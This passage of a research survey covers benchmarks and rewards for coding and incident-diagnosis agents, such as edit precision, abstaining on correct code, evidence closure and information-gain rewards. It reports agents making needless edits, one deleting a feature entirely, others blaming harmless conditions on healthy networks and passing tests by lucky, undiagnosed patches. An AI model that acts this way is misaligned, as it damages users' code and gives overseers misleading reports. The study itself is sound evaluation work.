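| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 27B, untrained | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
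| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Test-only training lowered both precision and the no-op rate at every model size. The no-op rate fell by 11 points in the smallest model but only 4 in the largest. On these new programs, unlike on the training tasks, the two smaller models edited slightly fewer lines than before training, but a smaller share of the edited lines needed changing. PreciseCoder had about the same pass rate as test-only training and cut the average edit to about three lines. Its no-op rate was well above that of the untrained models, although at 4B it varied by about six points between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, passed 86.1% of the programs with a precision of 61.5% and a no-op rate of 48.0%.

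The last column is less favourable to PreciseCoder. Its 9B model edited about 48% of the correct programs and broke 11.8%, or roughly one in four of those it edited. After test-only training, the same model edited 69% and broke 11.4%, or about one in six of those it edited. Test-only training taught the model to make more unneeded edits, but also edits that pass tests.

### Why restraint can come without a reward for it

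PreciseCoder never rewards the model for changing nothing, so *b* is zero, as in test-only training, and the threshold for submitting some patch is still zero. Something else must have caused the rise in the no-op rate.

The inequality can also apply to a single line. Under PreciseCoder, each unneeded line lowers the precision of an otherwise good repair, so a doubtful edit to even one line is now a risk. A model that learns to avoid doubtful edits line by line may also leave a correct program unchanged. This is an inference, but it fits the finding that models with higher edit precision also had higher no-op rates (correlation 0.87).

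In a separate experiment, Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to the test-only training and, on these programs, rewarded the models for changing fewer lines as well as for passing the tests. The no-op rate rose to 73.7% for the 4B model and 71.8% for the 9B, well above PreciseCoder's. But compared with test-only training, the pass rate on faulty programs fell from 55.1% to 50.6% for the 4B model and from 63.9% to 61.3% for the 9B. The inequality predicts this kind of drop, because a higher threshold also rules out some unlikely patches that would have worked.

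Adding a sentence to the prompt that permits abstaining, which worked well in FixedBench, helped every model here too. With it, the untrained 4B model's no-op rate rose to 68.3%, the test-only model's to 51.4% and PreciseCoder's to 71.9%. The untrained model with that sentence abstained more often than PreciseCoder did without it. But even with permission, the test-only 4B and 9B models remained 17 to 20 points below their untrained versions.

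### Penalising the size of the edit

A simpler remedy is to take points off for large edits. In EA-GRPO, a failed attempt earns 0 and a passing one earns

1 − *β* × penalty

where the penalty is between 0 and 1 and rises with the size of the edit compared with the other passing attempts. It applies only when enough of the group passes, so that the model doesn't learn to make small edits before it can repair anything. Zhan and colleagues used Ke and colleagues' preferred settings, a required pass rate of 80% and *β* = 0.05. In a group of six, at least five attempts have to pass before size matters, and even the largest passing edit loses at most 0.05.

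In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) used a harsher penalty. A failed repair earns −0.2, while a passing one earns 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, which is how much more of the program the model changed than the reference repair did, as a fraction of the program's length. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one.

Zhan and colleagues argue that penalizing edit size lowers the pass rate, because edit size is a poor predictor of whether a repair works. A size penalty counts needed and unneeded lines the same way. Among the untrained models' attempts, passing had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.14 with smaller edits and above 0.62 with F1.

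The evidence for the trade-off is mixed. Compared with test-only training, EA-GRPO lowered the 4B model's pass rate by 1.8 points and the 9B model's by 4.6, but raised the 27B model's by one point. In Ke and colleagues' experiments, the 7B model's pass rate on Verilog was 68.7%, about the same as with test-only training, and 68.1% of its attempts passed without changing more than the reference did. A stronger penalty did lead to fewer correct repairs in Python. Zhu and colleagues found a gain on kinds of bug absent from training, where their 4B model's pass rate was 78.2% with the penalty and 73.5% with a reward for correctness alone.

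The effect of penalizing large edits can also carry over to quite different code. Zhu and colleagues trained models on artificial Python bugs and tested them on real Java bugs. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 52 to 35 tokens, while its pass rate stayed at about 7%. Training by imitation carried over less well. A model that learned to copy minimal repairs fixed 93% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 46% with new kinds.

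### Which part of the reward matters

Zhan and colleagues also trained the 4B model with parts of their reward.

| Reward | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| F1 only | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| Tests and precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Tests and recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests and F1, without the correction | 52.2% | 66.1% | 2.8 |
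| Tests and F1, with the correction (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

The correction sets recall to 1 whenever the whole program passes. Without it, a working repair can lose credit if its structure differs from the reference, because the software can't match up the blocks. The correction recovered about three points of pass rate.

Adding recall cut the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.8 and gave the highest pass rate. This is the most surprising row in the table, because recall doesn't penalise extra lines. It may be because recall gives credit for each fault separately, and a model that rewrites everything seldom produces a block that fits into the reference repair. If so, part of the benefit comes from rewarding the model for repairing the right place. The exact weight on F1 mattered little, as pass rate and precision each varied by at most 2.5 points between weights of one sixth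 and five sixths.

### Larger repairs and code that is already fixed

The training used only short programs with single-line bugs, but the models also made smaller edits on harder tasks. On PDB-Wild, PreciseCoder raised precision by 17 to 20 points and pass rates by 10 to 13 points over the untrained models. The 4B model's average edit fell from 37.8 lines to 10.8.

After PreciseCoder training, the 9B model resolved 32.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 25.9% before training and 28.1% after test-only training. The 27B model resolved 70.8%, compared with 67.9% and 69.5%. Its gain over test-only training is only six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. After PreciseCoder training, the 9B model's successful patches were on average 29% longer than the developers' patches, compared with 58% longer after test-only training.

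Zhan and colleagues also applied the developers' patch before the agent started, as FixedBench does. The 27B model then broke 8.9% of the repositories after PreciseCoder training, 13.1% after test-only training and 11.0% without either. These figures count broken repositories, not needless edits, so they aren't comparable with FixedBench's rates.

### What a small edit doesn't prove

The models' written reasoning raises doubts about how PreciseCoder produces restraint. On the correct programs, the 9B model rarely decided that the code was fine. It proposed one bug after another and reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 99% of the programs. On average, it wrote its most repeated sentence 195 times.

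The untrained 9B model reached the limit on only 51% of programs. When it did, it left the code unchanged 55% of the time, compared with 52% for PreciseCoder. When either model stopped earlier, it nearly always edited the code. At this size, the no-op rate rose from 36.6% to 51.6% because the trained model reaches the limit more often, not because it decides better once there. The 4B results look better, since the no-op rate among runs that reached the limit rose from 46% to 63%. The test-only 9B model also usually reached the limit but left the code unchanged in only 34% of those runs, so the choice of reward affects more than the length of the run.

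GPT-5.6 Sol's precision rose by 4.6 points and its pass rate by 1.2 points when Zhan and colleagues gave it the 9B PreciseCoder model's reasoning along with the task. They think the useful parts of the reasoning are the line it identifies and its judgement of each edit, but they didn't test those parts separately.

The experiments cover only Python and models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest models is unknown. The method also needs a reference repair for every training task. Many real bug reports lack one, but a model can supply it if its repair passes the tests. Checking the blocks increased training time by 5 to 7%.

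Precision also depends on the quality of the tests. Raising the checkout's time limit from two seconds to ten is a one-line edit. If the only test is whether a checkout completes, the substitution would count that line as a full repair, with perfect precision and recall, even though the index is still missing. The reward also doesn't depend on what the model knew when it made the edit. In the main experiments, the model read the program and its description and answered without running anything. Even the version trained as an agent could only view and edit the file, not run the tests. Because the model couldn't reproduce a failure or try a discriminating test, this training couldn't teach it to do either.

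## How can a benchmark tell a diagnosis from a lucky fix?

Tests on the final code can't distinguish an agent that understood the fault from one that stumbled on a working patch. A benchmark can also require the agent to name the fault, but an agent can guess that too. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the chance of picking the faulty component at random in each of 90 cloud incidents. It ranged from 0.25% to 16.7%, with a median of 3.45%. A simple statistical rule that ranks components by how far their measurements deviate from normal did much better, putting the right one first in 38.9% of cases. Bi and colleagues also cite audits in which rules that used no data from the incident scored high on existing benchmarks.

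In some incidents, an agent can only guess at the cause. Bi and colleagues screened 542 candidate cases and rejected 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the recorded data.

### Grading the evidence

A benchmark can also check whether the agent saw the facts that support its answer. For *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues created 754 incidents, covering 57 types of fault, in two applications on a real cluster. They confirmed that each fault had taken effect and recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned. Agents choose which commands to run on the recording, and the same command always returns the same result, so every agent faces an identical incident. Each agent then names the faulty component and the type of fault.

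An investigation has "evidence closure" if the agent's commands returned all the facts that the benchmark's annotators consider necessary to support the answer. In one case, a currency service receives no requests. Kubernetes sends requests to programs whose labels match a routing rule. This rule requires two labels, and the programs have only one of them. The annotators listed four facts:

- M1: the rule currently matches no programs
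- M2: the rule requires both labels
- M3: the programs lack the second label
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the rule and the programs' labels

Closure requires M1, plus either M4 or both M2 and M3. An agent that sees only M1 and M2 can still give the right answer, but it hasn't confirmed the mismatch. The agent can establish most facts with any one of several commands, and extra commands don't count against it.

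GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68% of cases on each application but reached closure in only 39% on the smaller one and 40% on the larger. It answered correctly without closure in 33.1% and 29.4% of all cases, nearly half of its correct answers. It had all the evidence but still answered wrongly in only 3.9% and 1.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% and 18.1% for Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. GPT-5 more often investigated too little, while Qwen3-14B more often used its evidence badly. A score for the answer alone would hide this difference, as well as differences between harnesses, which organise the investigation. With the same model, GLM-5.1, two harnesses gave the right answer in 62% and 63% of cases on the larger application but reached closure in 50% and 71%.

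But a correct answer without closure isn't necessarily a guess. Wang and colleagues read 100 such runs from three models. In 5%, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had missed. In 22%, the agent had guessed, since the evidence still fitted more than one cause. In the other 73%, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without checking the configuration or state behind it. Wang and colleagues count these as incomplete investigations, but a message that fits only one cause can be enough to identify the fault. If GPT-5's runs divide in the same proportions, outright guesses make up only about 7% of its cases, though this estimate is rough because the sample mixed three models.

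The repair can still depend on the missing facts. In one run, the agent saw that a routing rule targeted programs labelled "shipping_service" and correctly reported a mismatch. But it never checked the programs' actual label, "shippingservice", so it would have had to guess the spelling to correct the rule.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared each coding agent's run with several successful runs on the same task, so that an agent didn't have to follow one particular route. It classed 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. But the score measures how orderly a run is and how much it resembles other successes. An agent can read, edit and test in a sensible order without knowing what is wrong, and the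 successful runs used for comparison may include lucky ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for data-processing systems, checks for evidence more directly by flagging unsupported correct answers as lucky guesses.

### Cases with nothing to fix

An agent can also collect sound evidence of something harmless and present it as the fault. To detect this, a benchmark needs cases in which the right answer is that nothing is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 support tickets about emulated computer networks. Of these, 80 accurately described a real fault, 48 named the wrong device or cause, and 72 were about a healthy network.

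Three agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the accurate tickets, and did about as well when the ticket blamed the wrong device (0.96) or cause (0.91). On healthy networks they averaged 0.82. Claude Code reported a fault there in 11% of the runs it finished, compared with 16% for an agent running on GPT-5 and 24% for SADE, which uses the same model as Claude Code but adds troubleshooting guides. In the runs with false reports, the agents usually found that the reported symptom was absent, then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame. Tseng and colleagues point out that when a fault exists, an agent that checks the ticket and an agent that believes it can reach the same diagnosis.

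SADE also received the highest marks for reasoning on the healthy networks, partly because it supported its claims with observations. Grading the evidence alone would therefore have missed its false alarms, and the benchmark needed healthy cases to reveal them.

The researchers then rewrote the tickets about healthy networks in five other ways. The percentages below are averages over the three agents and leave out runs that ended without an answer.

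| Ticket about a healthy network | Runs that reported a fault |
|---|---|
| Technical, with a suspected cause | 17% |
| Non-technical, certain of a false cause | 16% |
| The same, but unsure of the cause | 35% |
| Unsure, and without addresses or device names | 47% |
| Non-technical and apologetic, with no suspected cause | 31% |
| The same, but in a demanding tone | 28% |

Apparently, an agent can check and reject a definite claim but has to keep searching when the complaint is vague. A benchmark with only one style of ticket could therefore make an agent look much better or worse than it would be in practice.

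Some of the tickets are also hard to refute. In one, users report that a network gateway "drops out for a few seconds at random", and a few successful connection tests can't rule out such a fault. The benchmark requires a yes or no on whether a fault exists, even though "I couldn't reproduce this" would be more accurate here than "nothing is wrong".

Newer coding models also make changes when nothing needs fixing. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five proposed code changes that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of its 25 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 edited it in all of theirs. Fable removed the new feature entirely in five runs. When an external checker reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five code changes are a small sample, and the request to fix them may have encouraged the edits.

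A benchmark containing only code that already works would reward an agent for doing nothing, so Gloaguen and colleagues also included faulty and partly fixed code in FixedBench.

### Comparing a run with a known repair

When the developers' repair is available, a benchmark can use it to locate where an agent went astray. TRAJEVAL, the method that Kim and colleagues applied to their 16,758 coding runs, treats the files and functions changed by the developers' patch as the relevant ones. It then scores which files the agent opened, which functions it read and which functions it edited. Each stage has two scores:

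recall = relevant items the agent reached ÷ all relevant items

precision = relevant items the agent reached ÷ all items the agent reached

In an invented example, the developers' repair changes two functions in one file. An agent opens ten files, including the right one, and reads twenty functions, including the two that the developers changed. It edits one of those two and one unrelated function. Searching and reading each have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, while editing has 0.5 for both.

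Recall helps classify failures. A failed agent with low recall for searching never found the right files, while one with high recall at all three stages edited the right functions but still wrote a bad patch. Using recall this way, Kim and colleagues found that most failures of the more capable models on SWE-bench Verified came after the agent had reached the right code.

A correct repair elsewhere in the program would score badly. Such repairs seem uncommon, at least on easier tasks. In 93.7% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions.

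Precision is harder to interpret. Agents opened 8 to 12 times as many files as the repair changed, but opening a file to rule out a competing cause also lowers precision. A benchmark that rewarded high precision in searching could discourage checks that tell competing causes apart. The editing scores depend only on location, so a wrong patch to the right function gets full marks.

Kim and colleagues derived two remedies from their results. One is to save an edit once it passes the tests, so that the agent can't spoil it later. This would have preserved the five correct patches that agents wrote and later destroyed, but those cases can't show how often an agent would save a wrong patch that happened to pass.

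The other remedy confirms to the agent that a file it has opened is relevant. Using the developers' patch to choose which files to confirm raised GPT-5's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 66.0% to 70.6%. Nobody has that patch in ordinary work, so the researchers also tried confirming files that at least three of six other models had opened. The success rate was then 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost compared with no confirmation, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). About half of these confirmations were for files that the repair didn't touch.

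### Finding the first decisive mistake

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) looked for the exact step where a failed coding run went wrong. They call a step a decisive error if a better action at that point, with everything before it unchanged, would have led to success. Taken literally, this definition would often pick the first step, because an agent given the right diagnosis at the start would usually succeed. The annotators therefore marked an error only once the agent had stopped considering several possibilities and settled on a flawed direction, which is close to what physicians mean by premature closure.

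Two annotators labelled 102 failed runs, which averaged 52 steps. In 41% of the runs, the first decisive mistake came while the agent was locating the code to change, and in 42% while it was writing the patch. Mistakes in checking the patch accounted for 11%, and trouble with tools or commands accounted for the rest. In 30 of the runs, the annotators replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but it doesn't establish that no earlier step did.

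The TrajAudit software automates the search. It hides routine output, forms a first guess from the failed test, and lets a language model retrieve hidden parts of the record as needed. It found the exact step in 52.0% of the runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods, and came within three steps in 65.7%. It did no better with access to the developers' patch (49.0%). The researchers suspect that the patch draws the model's attention to the edits and away from earlier mistakes in planning, but the difference is only three runs.

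The method needs a failed test to start from, so it couldn't find lucky fixes even if it were perfectly accurate. On successful runs, a benchmark has to examine the evidence instead.

### Why simple counts are weak measures

The numbers of files read, steps taken and minutes spent before the first edit are poor measures of diagnosis, though they are much easier to record than evidence. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of agent and model on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every combination opened at least one file from the developers' patch in at least about 98% of tasks, but success rates ranged from 64.2% to 78.4%. Almost every failed run had therefore also opened one of these files.

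How early the first edit seems depends on whether it is measured in steps or as a share of the run. Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness edited a relevant file after fewer steps than any other combination of model and harness. GLM-5 had longer runs, so its first relevant edit looks earlier as a share of the run than as a number of steps. The two models solved almost the same share of tasks, 71.4% and 71.6%.

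A long investigation can also be repetitive. In Cloud-OpsBench, Qwen3-8B averaged almost 16 steps on the smaller application but reached evidence closure in only 19% of cases, and 45% of its commands repeated earlier ones. GLM-5.1 reached evidence closure in 65% of cases with about half as many steps.

Shu and colleagues tried to improve on raw counts by using fixed rules to flag particular patterns. Their most consistent warning sign was the "search loop", in which an agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without an edit or a test. It appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones, and was also more common in failed runs on a second, harder benchmark. But it was about twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, and ten reads in a row may be a careful investigation. Another rule flags runs with no recognised test command near the end. It flagged slightly more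 of the successful runs (63.2%) than of the failed ones (58.2%). Shu and colleagues recommend such rules for choosing which runs to inspect, and don't claim that they explain why a run failed.

Patch size is an equally unreliable guide. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measures unneeded edits more directly by removing each block of an agent's patch in turn and checking whether the tests still pass. On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches were longer than the developers' mainly because they added tests and documentation. On average, 11% of the blocks of code in a patch were unneeded by this measure, but a block that handles an untested case would also count as unneeded.

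### Two agents and the choice of tasks

The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, agent A repairs 70% of faulty programs and leaves 40% of sound ones alone, while agent B repairs 68% and leaves 90% alone. Adding an equal number of sound programs to a benchmark of faulty ones would move B from second place to first.

| Agent | Faulty programs repaired | Sound programs left alone | Score on an even mix |
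|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| B | 68% | 90% | 79% |
| One that never edits | 0% | 100% | 50% |

On faulty programs alone, A leads by two points. On an even mix, B leads by 24, and A does only slightly better than an agent that never edits anything. If *s* is the share of sound programs, A scores 70 − 30*s* and B scores 68 + 22*s*. B takes the lead when

*s* > 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 4%

An ordinary repair benchmark, where *s* is zero, would therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order for almost any workplace where some complaints are mistaken. The true share of mistaken complaints varies between workplaces, so a benchmark should report the two rates separately as well as any combined score.

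### A specification for a good test

No benchmark described here combines all of these safeguards. For the online shop with the missing index, one that did could work as follows.

1. The builders prepare three versions of the shop. In the first, the index is missing. In the second, someone has restored it, but a similar index is missing from another table that the checkout reads. In the third, both indexes are in place and the complaint is out of date. Each version comes with several differently worded complaints.
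2. The agent submits a diagnosis before it can make a permanent change, much as Clark and colleagues collect a diagnosis separately from the repair in SREGym. It may roll back a release or use another reversible mitigation at any time, because restoring service first is often right. The grader checks whether the agent's commands returned the supporting facts, accepts different routes to them, and allows "no fault found" and "could not reproduce" as answers.
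3. The agent can't see the checks on the repair. One of them runs the checkout on a much larger orders table, where a longer time limit would no longer hide the missing index.
4. The service has to stay healthy under continued traffic and after a restart, as Fu and colleagues require in Incident-Arena, and nothing else may break.

The last two requirements matter because a system can look repaired when it isn't. One task in *InfraBench* (2026) reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity didn't match its record in the central registry. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without checking the key it referred to, so the outdated record stayed in place. Others corrected the record but made another server unreachable.

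## How can diagnosis itself be rewarded?

Rewarding an agent only for a working repair can't reliably teach diagnosis, because a repair can work without one. *DataTrace* tested blind patches, such as deleting duplicate rows, on faulty data-processing systems. The patches restored the expected output in 51% of the tasks where a simple check could detect the fault, but addressed the object at fault in only about 6%. To reward diagnosis, training must also score something else, such as the agent's account of the fault or the evidence it gathered.

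### Paying for the right answer

The simplest way is to plant a hidden fault and reward the agent for naming it. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) does this with simulated advertising campaigns. The simulator changes one thing, such as the bids or the ad's appeal to mobile users, and generates the resulting daily figures. The agent queries these figures and chooses among twelve causes, including "no signal", which means nothing has changed beyond ordinary variation. For some causes, it must also name the affected group of users. A separate program admits a case only if the visible data are enough to identify the cause.

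The reward is

0.65 × partial credit + 0.30 × full credit + 0.05 × readable format

A wrong cause earns no partial credit. A right cause earns 0.5 plus half the overlap between the named group and the true one, or 1 if the case doesn't call for a group. Full credit is 1 only if the whole answer is right. For example, if the ad has worn out for mobile users in the United States, an answer that names the right cause but a group with no overlap earns 0.5 in partial credit.

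| Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right cause, mobile users in the United States | 1.00 |
| Right cause, mobile users | 0.54 |
| Right cause, entirely wrong group | 0.38 |
| Wrong cause | 0.05 |

The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-35B to imitate 1,200 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8, then applied reinforcement learning with this reward on 4,472 cases. On 235 new cases, the model's share of fully correct answers rose from 15.9% to 63.7% after imitation and 75.7% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5, without special training, reached 68.6%. The trained model made about 12 tool calls per case, down from 22 before training, so it didn't improve by investigating for longer.

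But its accuracy on the "no signal" cases, where nothing was wrong, fell from 76% after imitation to 49% after reinforcement learning. The test had only 20 such cases, with five runs on each, but the drop is large. The reward is the same for a false alarm and a missed cause, so a model gains by naming a cause whenever one seems more likely than "no signal". The agent also has to list its evidence, but Sun and colleagues don't score it, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound diagnosis.

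*ORACL* (2026) uses a similar reward for cloud applications. A model earns credit for naming the true causes and for locating the faulty pod, which is Kubernetes's unit for running a program. A penalty discourages excessive guessing.

### Paying for the evidence too

*DataTrace* also scores how an agent reaches its answer. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates still has the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard. The researchers planted the fault and can trace these connections automatically, so they know which objects an agent should inspect. An agent that reads only the dashboard and a log, then blames the exchange rates, is right but has covered only a third of the evidence. The benchmark counts a correct answer as unsupported if coverage is below one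 half.

The researchers specified the paper's most detailed reward but did not train on it. It is a state machine, a program that moves from one state to the next as the agent makes particular observations. The required evidence is the smallest set of observations that separates the true cause from every decoy (a plausible but wrong cause). The machine would reward the agent for each of these observations and then for confirming the cause.

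For the checkout that times out, the set could contain two checks. Timing the query by itself inside the database would rule out a locked table, too few connections and a slow network. Checking how long the query took last week would rule out a time limit that had always been too low. The agent would earn some reward for each check, and then for naming the missing index.

The reward that the researchers actually used is simpler:

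correct × (*a* + *b* × coverage) − *d* × decoy blamed

Here "correct" and "decoy blamed" are each 1 or 0, and *a*, *b* and *d* are fixed weights. Evidence adds to the reward only if the answer is correct. With invented weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a correct diagnosis with all the evidence earns 1.5, the lucky guess about exchange rates earns 1.17, and blaming a decoy subtracts 0.5.

Two rounds of GRPO with this reward raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7% on about 500 held-out runs. The share of correct answers that were unsupported fell from 16.3% to 5.4%.

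Removing lucky guesses from the training data did not have the same effect. When the researchers trained the model to imitate runs that inspected the evidence and ruled out the decoys, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 34.1%, but the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 9.8% to 39.3%. They suggest that the model learned to give decisive answers without learning to work them out. They also trained it on pairs of runs with the same correct answer, one supported and one not, to prefer the supported run, but this didn't help either.

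Reinforcement learning itself may matter more here than the reward for evidence. On one kind of fault, a renamed column, training with a reward for correct answers alone lowered the unsupported share from 62.2% to 29.2%. Adding the reward for evidence lowered it to 20.8%, so about four fifths of the improvement came without that reward. GRPO also needs some well-supported attempts to compare with the others. Qwen2.5-14B solved the renamed-column tasks but almost never inspected the evidence, and two rounds of training barely changed its unsupported share (27.6% before, 26.3% after).

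Coverage also counts evidence that an agent opened but did not use. In a small pilot, the researchers reran tasks and hid each piece of required evidence as the agent reached it. Of 17 runs that had originally ended in a correct, supported diagnosis, only two now ended in a different answer. In the other 15, the remaining evidence may have been enough, or the agents may have paid little attention to what they opened. For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found that the share of the right files an agent had opened predicted success poorly.

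### Adding the two rewards together

*DataTrace* multiplies the scores for correctness and evidence, whereas *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) adds them. The task in the second paper is to rate, on a five-step scale, how strongly published experiments support a link between a gene and a disease. A supervising model chooses which specialised agents should read which articles, then gives the rating.

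The outcome reward is 4 for the right rating and falls by 2 for each step away from it. The process reward compares the supervisor's choices with those in expert records, using *F*, the same F1 score that combines precision and recall in PreciseCoder:

process reward = 8 × *F*³ − 4

It also subtracts half a point for each badly formed request. The total reward is the average of the outcome and process rewards. Cubing *F* heavily penalizes a half-right investigation. The process reward is −3 when *F* is 0.5 and about 0.1 when *F* is 0.8.

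The researchers trained on 931 gene–disease pairs and tested on 220. With Qwen3-4B, training on the outcome alone raised accuracy from 19.5% to 73.2%, but the F1 score for the evidence found fell from 0.417 to 0.392. The mixed reward gave the same accuracy and an evidence F1 score of 0.520. Across six combinations of model size and system design, the mixed reward gave higher accuracy than outcome-only training in four, equal accuracy in one and lower accuracy in one.

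Adding the rewards can rank a wrong rating above the right one. A rating two steps off with perfectly chosen evidence earns 2, while the right rating with an *F* of 0.5 earns only 0.5. This may help early in training, when right answers are rare, but a repair agent trained this way could earn a good reward without identifying the fault.

The method also needs expert records of which evidence mattered, and few software teams keep them. Lee and colleagues had the supervisor make all its requests in one batch, so it could learn which evidence experts usually consult but not how to choose the next test after seeing a result.

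### Learning the reward from ranked runs

A judge can often tell which of two investigations was better without assigning a value to every step. In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) used such rankings to learn a reward for operations agents. They collected 819 diagnostic runs on 12 incidents from ITBench. A language model that could see the true fault scored how well each run identified the cause and traced its effects.

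A small neural network then learned a reward for each step, chosen so that better runs had higher totals. If two runs have total rewards *A* and *B*, the model's probability that the second is better is

exp(*B*) ÷ (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*))

A lead of one point therefore means a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the step rewards until these probabilities fit the judge's rankings.

The researchers used the learned reward to train a separate, much simpler program that rates the components that could be inspected next. They left the language model unchanged, and the program influenced it by adding suggestions to the prompt, removing unpromising components from the list to inspect, or reordering that list.

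In 15 runs of each of six test incidents, agents with this help diagnosed more accurately than the original agent. The gains were statistically significant for two of the three ways of describing an investigation to the program. Programs trained with the learned reward also did better than those trained only on the final result or by imitation. In one version, removing unpromising components cut the text the agent read from 439,000 to 305,000 tokens per run.

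Rankings of whole runs provide little information about how much credit each step deserves. If good runs usually begin by checking the network, the learned reward may favour that check even in incidents where it rules nothing out. The judge's mistakes can also distort the reward, although Yang and colleagues chose a method designed to tolerate some wrong rankings.

### Training an agent to write the test

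For coding agents, a good test can stand in for part of a diagnosis. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write a test from the bug report and another to repair the code. The test-writing model doesn't see the patch, and the repair model can't alter the test.

In training, the test has to fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' repair. The researchers also run it on up to eight other patches that they know to be right or wrong, and calculate

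balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of right patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

| Result of the submitted test | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Passes on the faulty code or fails on the repair | 0 |
| Behaves correctly on both, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

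This reward favours discriminating tests that separate right repairs, such as restoring the shop's index, from wrong ones, such as raising its time limit. It doesn't require the agent to say where the fault is.

The test-writing model first imitated 5,000 runs by a stronger model and then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of its tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code was 22.2% before training, 39.6% after imitation, and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The untrained repair model solved 61.2% of the tasks without the test writer's tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained test writer, and 64.1% with tests from the trained one. When both models were trained, the rate was 72.6%.

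The repair model isn't rewarded for investigating before it edits. It writes its first patch before it sees any test result. A patch that succeeds at once earns the highest reward, 1.5, even if it was a lucky guess, while one that succeeds after revision earns 1.0. Removing this advantage lowered the final success rate slightly, to 71.4%, so Tao and colleagues may have good reason to reward direct repairs.

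### What a test is worth

None of these rewards directly measures how much an observation narrows the search. Expected information gain, a measure from information theory, is the average amount by which a test's result reduces uncertainty about the cause. When all possible causes are equally likely, the uncertainty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so four causes give 2 bits.

Suppose the failed checkouts have four equally likely causes: a missing index, a locked table, too few database connections or a slow network.

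| Observation | Causes left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The database's own record of how long the query took | Two, whatever the result | 1 bit |
| Whether the database reads the whole table | One (a quarter of the time) or three | 0.81 bits |
| The same timeout log again | Four | 0 bits |

The first observation separates the missing index and the locked table, which make the recorded time long, from the other two. The second singles out the missing index. If the answer is no, three causes remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the expected gain is

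2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58) ≈ 0.81

Two even splits always find the cause in two tests, while checking the causes one by one takes 2.25 on average.

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) scores models' questions this way in guessing games where all the possible answers are known. Real incidents come with no such list. *CIGPO* (2026), a training method for agents that read evidence in several turns, avoids needing one. It uses a second, unchanging model to estimate the probability of the true answer before and after each turn, and the turn earns

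log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If a log line raises the probability of "missing index" from 25% to 50%, the gain is 1 bit. A misleading line that lowers the probability reduces the agent's reward. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the second model infers what the evidence implies.

*InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards a turn according to how much the new information changes the agent's next action, and combines this with a reward for the final result. A misleading observation can also change the next action, so the per-turn reward measures influence more than usefulness.

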